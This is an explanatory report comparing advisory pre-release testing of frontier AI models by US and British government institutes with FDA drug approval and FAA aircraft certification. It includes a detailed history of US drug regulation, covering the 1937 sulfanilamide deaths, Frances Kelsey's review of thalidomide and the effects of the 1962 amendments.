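# Government testing of AI models without power to block release, compared with drug approval and aircraft certification

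## What a reviewer can do before a product is released

Pre-market review is any official examination of a product before it goes on sale or into use. Governments have long reviewed medicines and airliners, and since 2023 they have also tested frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Drug and aircraft regulators have the power to block, meaning the legal authority to delay or refuse a product's release. The government institutes that test AI models in the United States and Britain do not. The importance of this difference depends on whether examination alone leads developers to change what they build, test and ship, or whether they do so only when a regulator can refuse release.

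In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in effect, even if the company believes the drug is safe.

For a new airliner, the barrier comes slightly later. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate when it finds that a design meets the applicable safety rules. Each individual aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, for which the U.S. Code requires conformity with the type certificate. The code's *Prohibitions and exemption* section bars anyone from operating a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate. A manufacturer can build an aircraft without a type certificate, but an airline may not put it into service.

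An AI developer can give a model to government testers, learn that it provides real help to people attacking computer networks, and still release it on schedule. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), in an account of its approach, described itself as "ultimately not responsible for release decisions".

The FDA decides on new drugs from evidence that the maker must supply. The FAA certifies aircraft designs and may delegate part of that work to the manufacturer's own employees, who make findings on the FAA's behalf. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models by agreement with their developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a statement from its parent agency, NIST. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI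 Safety Institute until February 2025, also tests models by agreement, before and after launch. It receives £66 million a year in public funding.

### Seven powers, from weakest to strongest

The weakest reviewers can test a product only when the developer offers it. Stronger reviewers can demand access to the product and the developer's records, publish findings, recommend changes, delay release, refuse it, or recall the product once people are using it. Only delay and refusal count as power to block. US and British law assigns these seven powers as follows.

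| Power | FDA (drugs) | FAA (aircraft) | CAISI and UK AISI (AI models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on request | Yes, and it may require samples | Yes, and it may make the applicant run the tests | Yes, by agreement |
| Demand access | Yes: an application must contain full reports of the maker's studies | Yes: penalties for knowingly withholding safety-critical information | No |
| Publish | Yes, from documents that makers must file | Limited, for example design data for long-inactive certificates | Selected results only |
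| Recommend changes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the developer may ignore them |
| Delay | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refuse | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recall | Yes: it can withdraw or suspend approval | Yes: it can suspend or revoke certificates | No |

Voluntary testing can still be thorough. NIST reported that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers measure what a model could do for someone who got past its protections. But this access lasts only as long as the developer consents. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI relies on the companies' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from a parliamentary inquiry by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, likewise finds that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action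 when the government and the company disagree about safety. Disagreement is the difficult case, because a power to refuse release may change little when both sides agree that a model is safe or that it is dangerous.

Britain may soon gain the power to demand access to AI companies and their platforms. In October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the purpose more narrowly, as learning how AI-related security incidents happen and stopping them from recurring.

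In the United States, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) offers developers a voluntary review and disclaims any licensing authority. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the government also required Anthropic to suspend access to one model. The table therefore describes the reviewers' standing legal powers, and officials elsewhere in government may have other means of pressure.

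Recall comes last because it affects a product that people already depend on. The FDA can withdraw an approval after a hearing, or suspend it at once if the Secretary of Health finds an imminent hazard to the public. The FAA may reinspect an aircraft at any time and then amend, suspend or revoke its certificate. Recall often achieves less than refusal. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) found that the FDA is significantly less able to act, and has a weaker record of acting successfully, once a drug is on the market. For some AI models, recall may be impossible. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can keep a copy, and no order to the developer will retrieve it. A regulator that lacks the power to refuse the release of such models cannot make up for that by recalling them.

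A power to refuse also needs a default for when the regulator has not yet answered. Under affirmative approval, a developer may not release a product until the regulator says yes. Under automatic clearance, the developer may go ahead if the regulator has not objected by a deadline. US drug law requires affirmative approval for sale to the public but uses automatic clearance for supervised trials in humans. A trial may begin 30 days after the company sends the FDA its trial design, manufacturing information and data from earlier tests, unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold". The agency can impose a hold at any time, for instance if the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the trial's participants.

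AI models get advisory testing, which is official testing whose findings the developer is free to ignore. The developer can release a model without waiting for the reviewer's answer, so no rule is needed for what happens if the reviewer doesn't give one.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to adapt the FAA's process to AI, defines "approval regulation" as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The definition includes both permission and evidence, but these are separable. A regulator could approve a product on thin evidence, or a law could require developers to produce thorough evidence and still let them decide whether to release the product.

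### Four questions to ask of each regime

Two regulators with the same power to refuse approval can affect a developer very differently. Much depends on who has to prove what, what happens when the reviewer is late, what consequences a bad finding has, and who knows enough to judge the product.

The burden of proof can fall on the developer, to show that a product is safe, or on the regulator, to show that it is dangerous. In drug law it falls on the maker. The FDA must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe, if they "do not show" that it is safe, or if the agency has too little information to tell. A missing study therefore counts against the company, whereas it would help the company if the regulator had to show danger. Aircraft law is similar. The FAA must find that a design meets its standards before certifying it, and it can require the applicant to carry out any tests it considers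 necessary. In advisory testing of AI models, nobody has to prove anything before release. The testers look for dangers themselves, and UK AISI does not declare a model "safe" if it finds none.

The FDA has 180 days, or longer if the applicant agrees, to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. If it misses that deadline, the company still cannot sell the drug, because the ban on unapproved drugs applies. The FAA and an applicant agree on times for the major stages of certification. A stage that overruns goes automatically to managers on both sides, but the applicant still has no certificate. If a missed deadline cleared the product automatically, a slow or understaffed regulator would benefit the developer. In advisory testing, the effective deadline is the launch date, which the developer chooses, and the developer can launch even if the testers have not finished.

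The third question is what a company loses after a bad finding. If the FDA refuses a drug, its maker earns nothing from it in the US market. The maker can appeal to a federal court of appeals within 60 days, but the court must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. An aircraft manufacturer that knowingly withholds safety-critical information about an airliner risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is probably small compared with losing the certificate. The AI Now Institute makes a similar point about technology companies, which often treat fines as a budgeted expense, and it attributes the FDA's real leverage to its control over market entry. It adds that doctors and insurers provide a second check, since they can decline to recommend or pay for a drug that the FDA has approved.

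A bad finding from advisory testers has no direct legal consequences for an AI developer. The company could still lose customers or damage its reputation, but only if people hear of the finding. UK AISI planned from the start to publish only some of its results. The Congressional Research Service noted that earlier US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

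Finally, developers usually know their products better than any official does, and the two agencies deal with this differently. A drug company can ask the FDA to agree on the design and size of its main trials in advance, which lets the agency help shape the evidence. Once testing begins, the agreement can change only with the company's written consent, or if the head of the FDA's reviewing division identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug. The FAA instead draws on outside expertise under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* section, which lets it delegate examination, testing and even the issuing of certificates to qualified private persons, and withdraw the delegation at any time. Before delegating work on airliner features whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, it must check the assumptions about how people will behave, unless it judges the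 matter routine.

AI testers have some expertise of their own. UK AISI said in 2024 that it kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate a test. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* instead stresses the institute's openness, citing the methods and findings it shares through Inspect, its public evaluation platform. Both accounts can be right if the testing software is public and the particular test questions are not. A harder problem is that testers may have no agreed standard to test against. UK AISI itself has judged the science too new for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

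People who favour stronger review disagree about how serious this is. The AI Now Institute argues that FDA-style checks suit particular uses of AI better than the underlying general-purpose models, because nobody can list in advance all the harms such a model might cause. *Certified Safe* gives a more favourable assessment, finding that the way companies develop frontier models fits an approval process well, though it counts writing specific, testable requirements among the main obstacles. If such requirements can't be written, a regulator could have full power to refuse a model but no sound basis for using that power.

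### What counts as a change, and why it is hard to measure

A developer can respond to review by changing the product's design, for example by using a different dose, wing or training method. It can do more testing. It can add safeguards without changing the product itself, such as a warning label, a procedure for pilots or a filter on a model's answers. It can launch later, or to a few customers first. Or it can abandon the product. Some of these responses do more for safety than others. A delay only postpones the harm if nobody learns or fixes anything in the meantime, and abandoning a safe product is a loss.

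Abandoned products are also the hardest to count, because many never reach the regulator. Suppose companies have 100 drugs in development, 20 of them dangerous, and the regulator catches every dangerous one. If the companies submit all 100, the regulator refuses 20%. If they expect the refusals, test harder and drop 18 of the dangerous drugs themselves, they submit 82 and the regulator refuses 2, or about 2.4%. Review has changed the companies' behaviour far more in the second case, yet the regulator looks more lenient. Both a very effective regulator and a useless one would therefore probably have a low refusal rate. The companies might also have dropped some safe drugs because proving safety cost too much, and refusal statistics would not include those either.

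Even when a developer visibly changes a model after a review, it may have planned the fix anyway. NIST credits CAISI's agreements with driving "voluntary product improvements", and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went into use. This work is useful, but AI companies also test their own models, and neither claim is evidence of how many of the same flaws they would have found and fixed before launch. The effect of a review is the difference between what the developer did and what it would have done without the reviewer, and only the first can be observed. Voluntary testing makes this effect even harder to estimate, because the companies that agree to it may be the ones that would have been careful anyway.

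Test scores can also be misleading. A developer that knows what the examiner will ask can prepare the product for those questions without reducing the underlying danger.

One partial way to measure a reviewer's influence is to compare developers' behaviour before and after a regulator gains or loses a power. This comparison is difficult because legislators often act after a disaster, which also gives developers their own reasons to take more care. Another way is to look for a case in which dated records show that the reviewer reported a flaw, the developer then changed the product, and the release followed. Drug law helps to create such records because it requires the FDA to put agreements on trial design in writing and add them to the official file. Advisory testers of AI models often work under confidentiality, so an outsider may see only the finished model and a few selected results, and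 be unable to tell whether the testers found a flaw before the developer fixed it.

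## Drugs from 1906 to 1962: from no review to required approval

Congress gave the FDA its powers over new drugs in 1906, 1938 and 1962, so researchers can compare what companies did before and after each change.

### Policing labels after sale

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 followed a campaign by Harvey Wiley, a government chemist, and exposés by journalists. *Part I* of the FDA's official history credits Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about the meat-packing industry, with the final push. The Act banned adulterated and misbranded drugs, but companies could sell a new drug without first showing it to any official. A lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court in 1973 that, under the 1906 Act, the government could only seize the goods or prosecute the seller. Officials could do neither until the drug was on the market, and they then had to prove their case in court.

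False claims about cures were especially hard to stop. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover them. Congress amended it a year later to cover them, but officials had to prove that the maker intended to defraud customers, so a maker who sincerely believed in a useless remedy could keep selling it.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chief chemist mixed 10% sulfanilamide, 16% water and 72% diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The company checked the product's colour, taste and smell but not its toxicity, since the law did not require safety tests. From 4 September it shipped 633 commercial lots and 671 samples for doctors, according to EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*. The first reports of deaths came from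 Tulsa, Oklahoma, in early October. The drug killed 71 adults and 34 children.

The FDA had no authority over the drug's safety. It seized the remaining bottles because Massengill had called the product an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs containing ethanol, which it did not contain. The same liquid would probably have been legal under a name such as "solution". The seizure saved up to 4,000 lives, according to The Scientist. A basic toxicity test on animals might well have exposed the poison before anyone drank it, so even a simple duty to test could have changed the outcome.

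A bill to replace the 1906 Act was already before Congress. Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) says that legislators had settled most of their disagreements by 1937 but that the bill had stalled. According to the FDA's *Part II*, public outcry over the deaths got the bill passed and also reshaped its drug provisions. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), by the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, notes that scholars now commonly explain new regulation this way. The deaths also make it harder to isolate the effect of the 1938 Act on drug companies.

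### Sixty days to object

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which President Franklin Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938, required companies to file an application with evidence that a new drug was safe for its proposed use. The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the government objected or extended its review, up to a limit of 180 days. OpenAI has since proposed the same default, automatic clearance, for AI models whose reviewers miss a deadline.

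The agency had few people to meet these deadlines. The FDA's *Part III* counts more than 6,000 applications in the first nine years and 13,000 by 1962, an average of over 500 a year. When Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined in August 1960, about a dozen medical officers reviewed new drugs, several of them half-time. Kelsey said in an oral history interview with the FDA that reviewers got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, because a drug could go on sale if they forgot about it. She understood that this had happened once.

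Requiring companies to file safety evidence did not ensure that the evidence was good. Kelsey was "quite shocked" by the quality of some of the work companies submitted. Many clinical trials were poorly run, and physicians qualified to judge them earned far more outside government.

### The thalidomide application

The West German company Grünenthal developed thalidomide in 1953 and began selling it in 1957 as a sleeping pill. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. On 12 September 1960, Grünenthal's American partner, the William S. Merrell Company, applied to sell the drug in the United States as Kevadon. Merrell already had five tons of thalidomide in US warehouses, according to Warsh (2018). Supervisors at the Food and Drug Administration expected no trouble from a sleeping pill and gave the file to Frances Kelsey, their newest medical officer.

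Kelsey reviewed Merrell's application with a chemist, Lee Geismar, and a pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama. Geismar could read German and found mistakes in Merrell's translations. Oyama questioned how well animals absorbed the drug. If little of it entered their blood, their survival after large doses was no evidence that it was safe for people. The clinical section held about 30 doctors' reports, and Kelsey judged most of them closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. The three found the application "incomplete in many respects", as WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts.

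On 10 November, the fifty-ninth day, Kelsey sent Merrell a letter calling the application incomplete. It listed gaps in the animal studies, the human studies and the evidence on long-term use, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. The 60 days ran only from the filing of a complete application, so Merrell had to send more material, and the count then started again. It restarted several times for thalidomide, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). The government had already given the same answer in 1954 to the sponsors of Krebiozen, a purported cancer drug.

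Accounts disagree about who had the burden of proof. Scientific American says Kelsey had to prove that the drug was unsafe, whereas WTOP says the law required evidence of safety. The second description fits the letter better, because Kelsey stopped the deadline from taking effect by naming missing studies, without proof of danger. But reviewers still had to find the gaps and describe them in writing within 60 days, or the company could sell the drug on whatever evidence it had filed.

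Merrell responded with more data and heavy pressure. Its contact man, Joseph Murray, called and visited repeatedly. In December 1960 he asked Kelsey for a meeting date because the company was anxious to start selling and needed to prepare its salesmen, according to a Kelsey memo quoted in KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019). Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* recounts that company representatives also complained to Kelsey's superiors. Merrell had hoped to launch in time for Christmas, the peak season for sedatives.

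Early in 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor, Leslie Florence, whose patients had developed peripheral neuritis after taking thalidomide for some time. This nerve damage causes painful tingling in the limbs and was possibly irreversible. The FDA asked Merrell for more proof of safety. Murray travelled to Europe and reported that the effect was not particularly serious and might come from a poor diet. The agency then had Merrell question doctors who were testing the drug in the United States, and they reported several cases too. On 25 May Kelsey wrote that Merrell had apparently known of the nerve damage without disclosing it forthrightly in the application. Murray called her letter slightly libellous. The FDA later investigated Merrell for negligence but could not establish it.

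The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy, because a drug that could injure an adult after a few months of use might also harm a fetus exposed for as many as nine. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It declined to run another study but offered to print a warning on the label. In September 1961 it brought its clinical investigators to a conference with the FDA to argue for approval. According to Kelsey's account to the FDA, the investigators stopped criticizing the agency when someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy and nobody had the data. Even then the participants discussed releasing the drug with a statement that its safety in pregnancy was unknown, so it is quite possible that the FDA would eventually have approved it with that statement.

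On 30 November 1961, 444 days after the application, Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application on 8 March 1962. Thousands of children abroad had been born with severe deformities.

The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* disputes that Kelsey acted heroically, and argues that the delay occurred only because the FDA was waiting for information from Merrell. Kelsey's own account supports part of this. The reviewers' objections were largely theoretical, and the news from Germany surprised them. But a reviewer who insists on getting missing evidence can prevent a harm that nobody has predicted, as long as the product stays off the market in the meantime. Merrell had the stock and wanted to sell by Christmas 1960, so without the review it would almost certainly have put the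 drug on sale. The result also depended on luck, because the evidence that settled the matter came from injuries in countries that had allowed the drug.

The FDA never formally refused thalidomide, so a count of refusals would omit the case, even though it did much for the agency's reputation. Carpenter, who wrote the FDA history *Reputation and Power*, called Kelsey's stand "the most vivid event in building this reputation" in the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010). Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)* explains Carpenter's view that the agency's power depends partly on how the public, Congress, scientists and drug companies regard it. A company that expects a lenient reviewer has less reason to pay for good trials, and Kelsey suspected that Merrell's application was so poor because the company had seen the drug succeed in Europe and expected easy approval.

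### The patients who received it anyway

Kevadon reached American patients even though it was kept out of pharmacies. The 1938 Act let companies supply unapproved drugs to doctors for investigation, and Merrell used this exemption to distribute more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 physicians, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of these patients were pregnant. For many of the doctors, the "trial" was really advance marketing. Merrell's salesmen told doctors that approval was close, and some doctors were told that they need not worry much about keeping records.

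The FDA knew of only 30 or 40 doctors who were testing thalidomide. Merrell sent its first warning letters on 5 December 1961 to a similarly small group, and the other doctors did not hear from the company until the following February or March. On 6 April 1962 Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who had examined affected children in Germany, showed Kelsey and a colleague the evidence. Five days later the agency asked Merrell for the name of every doctor who had received the drug. The list had more than 1,000 names, and FDA staff set out to visit all of the doctors and collect the remaining supplies.

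Kelsey told the FDA's interviewers that the agency had found about 17 affected births in the United States. It traced ten to Merrell's trial supplies and the others to thalidomide from abroad. The true number could be higher, since doctors had kept poor records and nobody could count the miscarriages.

Confusion about the drug's status also led an investigator to dismiss evidence. H. Weicker, who was studying the deformities in Germany, wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen similar cases. Only those in Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, had. Weicker discounted these cases because he believed that thalidomide was on general sale in the United States and would therefore have caused deformities all over the country. But the drug had reached only some doctors' patients, so this pattern was what one would expect if it was the cause.

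### What the 1962 amendments changed

Senator Estes Kefauver had held long hearings on the drug industry, and the fight over new legislation had lasted five or six years. In July 1962 Morton Mintz reported the thalidomide story in the *Washington Post*. Congress then passed the amendments quickly and unanimously, and they became law on 10 October.

The 1962 amendments required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold. Under the old rule, a drug was cleared automatically unless the FDA objected in time, and the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide only by answering each submission before the deadline. The new rule depended less on an alert reviewer, but it also meant that a slow one could keep a good drug from patients.

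The amendments also required proof that a drug worked. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-781* (1962) requires "substantial evidence", which it defines as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, by qualified experts. The results must allow such experts to conclude fairly and responsibly that the drug has the effect claimed on its label. A controlled trial compares patients who receive the drug with others who do not, so testimonials like those in the Kevadon file would not qualify. This requirement owed more to Kefauver's hearings than to thalidomide, which did help people sleep, so it alone would not have kept thalidomide off the market.

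The rules on human trials addressed Merrell's conduct more directly. Under the amendments and the regulations that followed in 1963, a company had to send the FDA its chemical and animal data, its trial plans and the names of its investigators before giving a new drug to people. It had to report alarming side effects immediately, and its investigators had to keep proper records. Senator Jacob Javits made a late addition requiring patients' consent, after the FDA's survey found that many patients had not known the drug was experimental.

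The new rules did not end the old practice at once. Kelsey, who became head of the branch that oversaw trials, recalled to the FDA that companies later gave DMSO, a solvent being tested as a drug, to large numbers of investigators, and that the agency again learned the investigators' names only afterwards.

### The Drug Efficacy Study

Congress also applied the effectiveness rule to drugs that the FDA had cleared for safety alone since 1938, about 4,000 of which were still on sale. The U.S. Supreme Court (1973) noted that, without transitional protection, most drugs on the market would have been illegal under the amended law unless experts generally recognised them as effective. Congress therefore gave companies two years before the FDA could withdraw a drug solely for lack of evidence that it worked.

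In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to assess the evidence. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, thirty panels of six experts each worked until June 1969 and covered about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses. An order reprinted in the National Academies' final report asked each maker for "the best data available" to support its medical claims. The panels rated the drugs as effective, ineffective or somewhere in between. Two panels handled some 300 heart and circulation products, according to the editorial *Cardiovascular Drugs*.

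The panels found only 12% of the drugs effective for all their claims. The average drug had nearly five approved uses and failed this test if the evidence for any one of them fell short, so the other 88% were not necessarily useless. A later tally gives a better idea of how many drugs were ineffective. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the FDA had dealt with 3,443 products by 1984 and found 2,225 effective and 1,051 (about 31%) not effective, with 167 pending.

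Fixed combinations of antibiotics drew particular criticism. Mintz, by then writing in *Science*, reported that five panels had examined combinations of an antibiotic with another antibiotic or a sulfonamide, and had singled out about 40 of them. Mintz (1969) wrote more generally in *FDA and Panalba* that manufacturers could not supply substantial evidence for one or more claims about a significant proportion of their products.

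The companies had a strong reason to send the panels their best evidence, since they could lose products without it. Where the evidence was thin, the most likely explanation is that nobody had done the trials. During the 24 years when the law required proof that a drug was safe but not that it worked, companies made thousands of medical claims without good support. This is strong evidence that many of them did not voluntarily prove their drugs worked, even when they had doctors to persuade and competitors to beat.

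The study is weaker evidence about the drugs themselves. A drug can work even if no good trial has shown that it does, and the panels judged older drugs by a standard that Congress had set only in 1962. The study also had no comparison group of drugs approved under the new law, so it cannot show how much the power to refuse approval improved later drugs, especially since better trial methods were spreading anyway.

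Makers of some older drugs never had to prove that their products worked. The exemption covered any product that was on sale in 1962, had no application in effect and no longer counted as a "new drug" under the old law, as long as its label stayed the same. The court in *Bentex Pharmaceuticals Inc v. Richardson* pointed out the odd result that companies which had gone through the FDA's review now had to prove effectiveness, while some that had not were permanently exempt.

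Removing a drug from the market also proved much slower than keeping one off it. According to an FDA page from 2022, a few of the effectiveness proceedings were still open sixty years after the amendments. Under FDA policy, those drugs could stay on the market until the agency reached a decision.

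## Drugs since 1962: how approval works and what it changed

The FDA decides whether to approve a new drug at the end of a development programme that often lasts most of a decade, so companies have to plan their trials around that decision years in advance.

### From the first human trial to the FDA's answer

After laboratory and animal tests, the company sends the FDA its trial plan and waits 30 days, during which the agency can impose a clinical hold. Testing in people then normally has three phases. In phase 1, a small group of people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can learn what doses they tolerate. In phase 2, patients take it so that researchers can look for early signs that it works and narrow down the dose. Phase 3 trials are larger and usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya (2014), in *Scientific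 and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, cite estimates that it takes eight years on average to get from the first human trial to approval, and that only one in six drugs entering trials is approved.

Companies can meet FDA reviewers while developing a drug. The most important meeting usually comes before phase 3, when the two sides discuss which patients to enrol, what dose to give and which end point to use. An end point is the result used to judge a trial's success, such as survival or pain relief. Much of what the FDA says at these meetings is only advice, but the company knows that the same agency will later judge the results, and that a poor choice of end point could force it to run another large trial.

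When an application arrives, the FDA checks whether it is complete enough to review, and may refuse to file it. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021), a study by FDA staff, examined 103 such refusals. Missing scientific or technical material accounted for 84.5% of the reasons. In 26.2% of the letters, the agency noted that the company had ignored advice given before submission. When companies resubmitted and won approval, the process took about 16 to 18 months longer than the overall figure for applications reviewed in 2018, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. A drug company can therefore ignore the FDA's advice, much as an AI developer can ignore a tester's, but the drug company may lose more than a year of sales. The letters don't show how many companies followed the advice, because those that did were less likely to receive one.

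The FDA then works to a deadline. For two decades before 1992 it had no effective time limit, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees in return for faster decisions. It now has six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement in treating a serious condition, and ten months for most others. Missing the deadline can endanger the agency's funding, because Congress has to renew the fee programme periodically. In August 2026 the FDA published its proposed commitments for the next renewal (Craven, 2026, *This Week at FDA*).

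If the FDA will not approve an application in its current form, it sends a complete response letter. The letter lists the deficiencies and may recommend ways to fix them, as the FDA's *Complete Response Letters* explains. The company can then abandon the application, or it can run another trial, supply missing data or change the proposed label, and resubmit.

### Why the FDA turns drugs down

Sacks and colleagues used the FDA's letters and internal reviews to study why first applications failed. They examined 302 new active ingredients that companies first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012, excluding diagnostic products and seven applications that companies withdrew before a decision. The FDA approved half of them (151) at the first attempt. Companies resubmitted 87 of the rest, and the FDA approved 71 of these by mid-2013, a median of 435 days after the first refusal. In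 total, it approved 222 of the 302 drugs (73.5%).

Many refusals concerned choices companies had made years earlier. In 24 cases the company had not established the right dose, which companies often settle early in development and seldom revisit in phase 3. In 20 cases the end point did not capture a meaningful benefit. Some cancer trials, for example, showed that the disease took longer to progress but not that patients lived longer. Companies had tested another 11 drugs on patients who did not resemble the people likely to use them. Twenty drugs beat a placebo but did not work well enough compared with existing treatments.

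A company could often answer a safety objection with a warning label or a programme to manage the risk, but it had more trouble winning approval for a drug that seemed not to work. Of the 39 drugs with safety problems alone, 61.5% were eventually approved, against 31.3% of the 48 with efficacy problems alone. In the trials of 11 drugs, more patients died on the new drug than on the comparison treatment, and the FDA approved none of the 11 during the study period. Some of those differences could have been due to chance, but the companies had the burden of proof and did not meet it. Sacks and colleagues stress that the FDA turned down many drugs because the evidence could not settle whether they were safe and effective, not because it showed they were unsafe or ineffective.

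The study relied on FDA reviewers to classify their own agency's reasons, and it could not count drugs that companies abandoned because they expected a refusal. It is still good evidence that the FDA's standards affect trial design, since a large share of the failures came from design choices that companies could have made differently. Sacks and colleagues recommended early and frequent talks between companies and the FDA about patients, end points and doses.

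According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the FDA approved 54.8% of drugs in the first round of review for applications filed between 2008 and 2012, and 71.9% under a later programme that added meetings during the review. The extra communication probably helped companies fix problems before the decision, though other changes in the same period may also have contributed. The meetings came too late for companies to redesign their trials, and they added to reviewers' workload.

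### The fall in new drugs after 1962

American companies' drug applications grew much longer as the FDA asked for more evidence. Parke-Davis, for example, submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968, according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. These were different kinds of drugs, so the page counts are only a rough guide to how much testing increased.

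Meanwhile, the number of new drugs fell. Companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (compounds not previously marketed) in the United States between 1957 and 1961. They introduced 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that, according to Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*.

The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, blamed the 1962 amendments for the whole decline. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from earlier growth in measures of demand, such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then forecast how many drugs would have appeared without the new law and attributed the entire shortfall to it. He estimated that the amendments saved consumers about $100 million a year in spending on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300–400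 million a year through fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition.

The FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had stayed roughly constant. Peltzman's model allowed for changes in demand before 1962, so the timing alone did not refute it. He also objected that the FDA's judgments of importance were subjective and that an unpublished version of its list showed a decline.

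A more serious problem is that the model could not separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes at about the same time. Researchers might have already made the easiest discoveries during the 1950s. Better toxicology made testing more expensive, and companies might have adopted it even without the law, to avoid lawsuits. Thalidomide also frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that the number of new drugs would have fallen even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing" for a couple of years.

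Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain. British companies had access to the same science and had also experienced the thalidomide disaster. Britain introduced safety reviews before sale in 1963 but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. The researchers measured how many new chemical entities each country's industry discovered and introduced at home, relative to its earlier research spending.

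| Period | US drugs per $100 million of research | UK drugs per $100 million of research |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1960–61 | 23.2 | 40.8 |
| 1962–66 | 5.4 | 23.2 |
| 1966–70 | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| 1970–74 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

*Spending is in constant 1963 dollars.*

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. Researchers assumed that, without the 1962 law, American productivity would have fallen at the British rate of about 15% a year. On that basis, they estimated that tighter regulation multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3 and accounted for more than a third of the total rise in costs.

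This is better evidence than Peltzman's forecast, though the two countries were not fully separate. British companies also wanted to sell in America, so the US law may have raised their costs too, and Britain had tightened its own rules in 1963. Both problems would make the estimate too low. The comparison also had only two years of British data from before 1962, and some other change in America could have contributed to the difference. British productivity fell faster than American productivity after Britain began requiring proof of efficacy, which fits the same explanation. The amendments probably caused a substantial part of the decline, but not all of it.

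It is harder to tell whether patients lost valuable drugs. Peltzman used assessments by hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association to argue that fewer than 10% of new chemical entities were ineffective, both before and after 1962. The Drug Efficacy Study had found about three times that share of older products ineffective. Part of the difference may be that the study also included combinations and new versions of old drugs, which Peltzman left out. If so, the amendments did more to remove ineffective variants than to keep ineffective new compounds off the market.

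The pharmacologist William Wardell instead studied particular drugs, and found that many had reached Britain earlier than the United States between 1962 and 1971. He judged that Americans had lost more from the delay than they had gained in safety. His work influenced the FDA more than Peltzman's because it named drugs and discussed their medical uses. One cause of delay was a single official who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, according to Seidman. The agency's managers later removed some of these bottlenecks, and in 1974 Wardell told Congress that the FDA had improved markedly.

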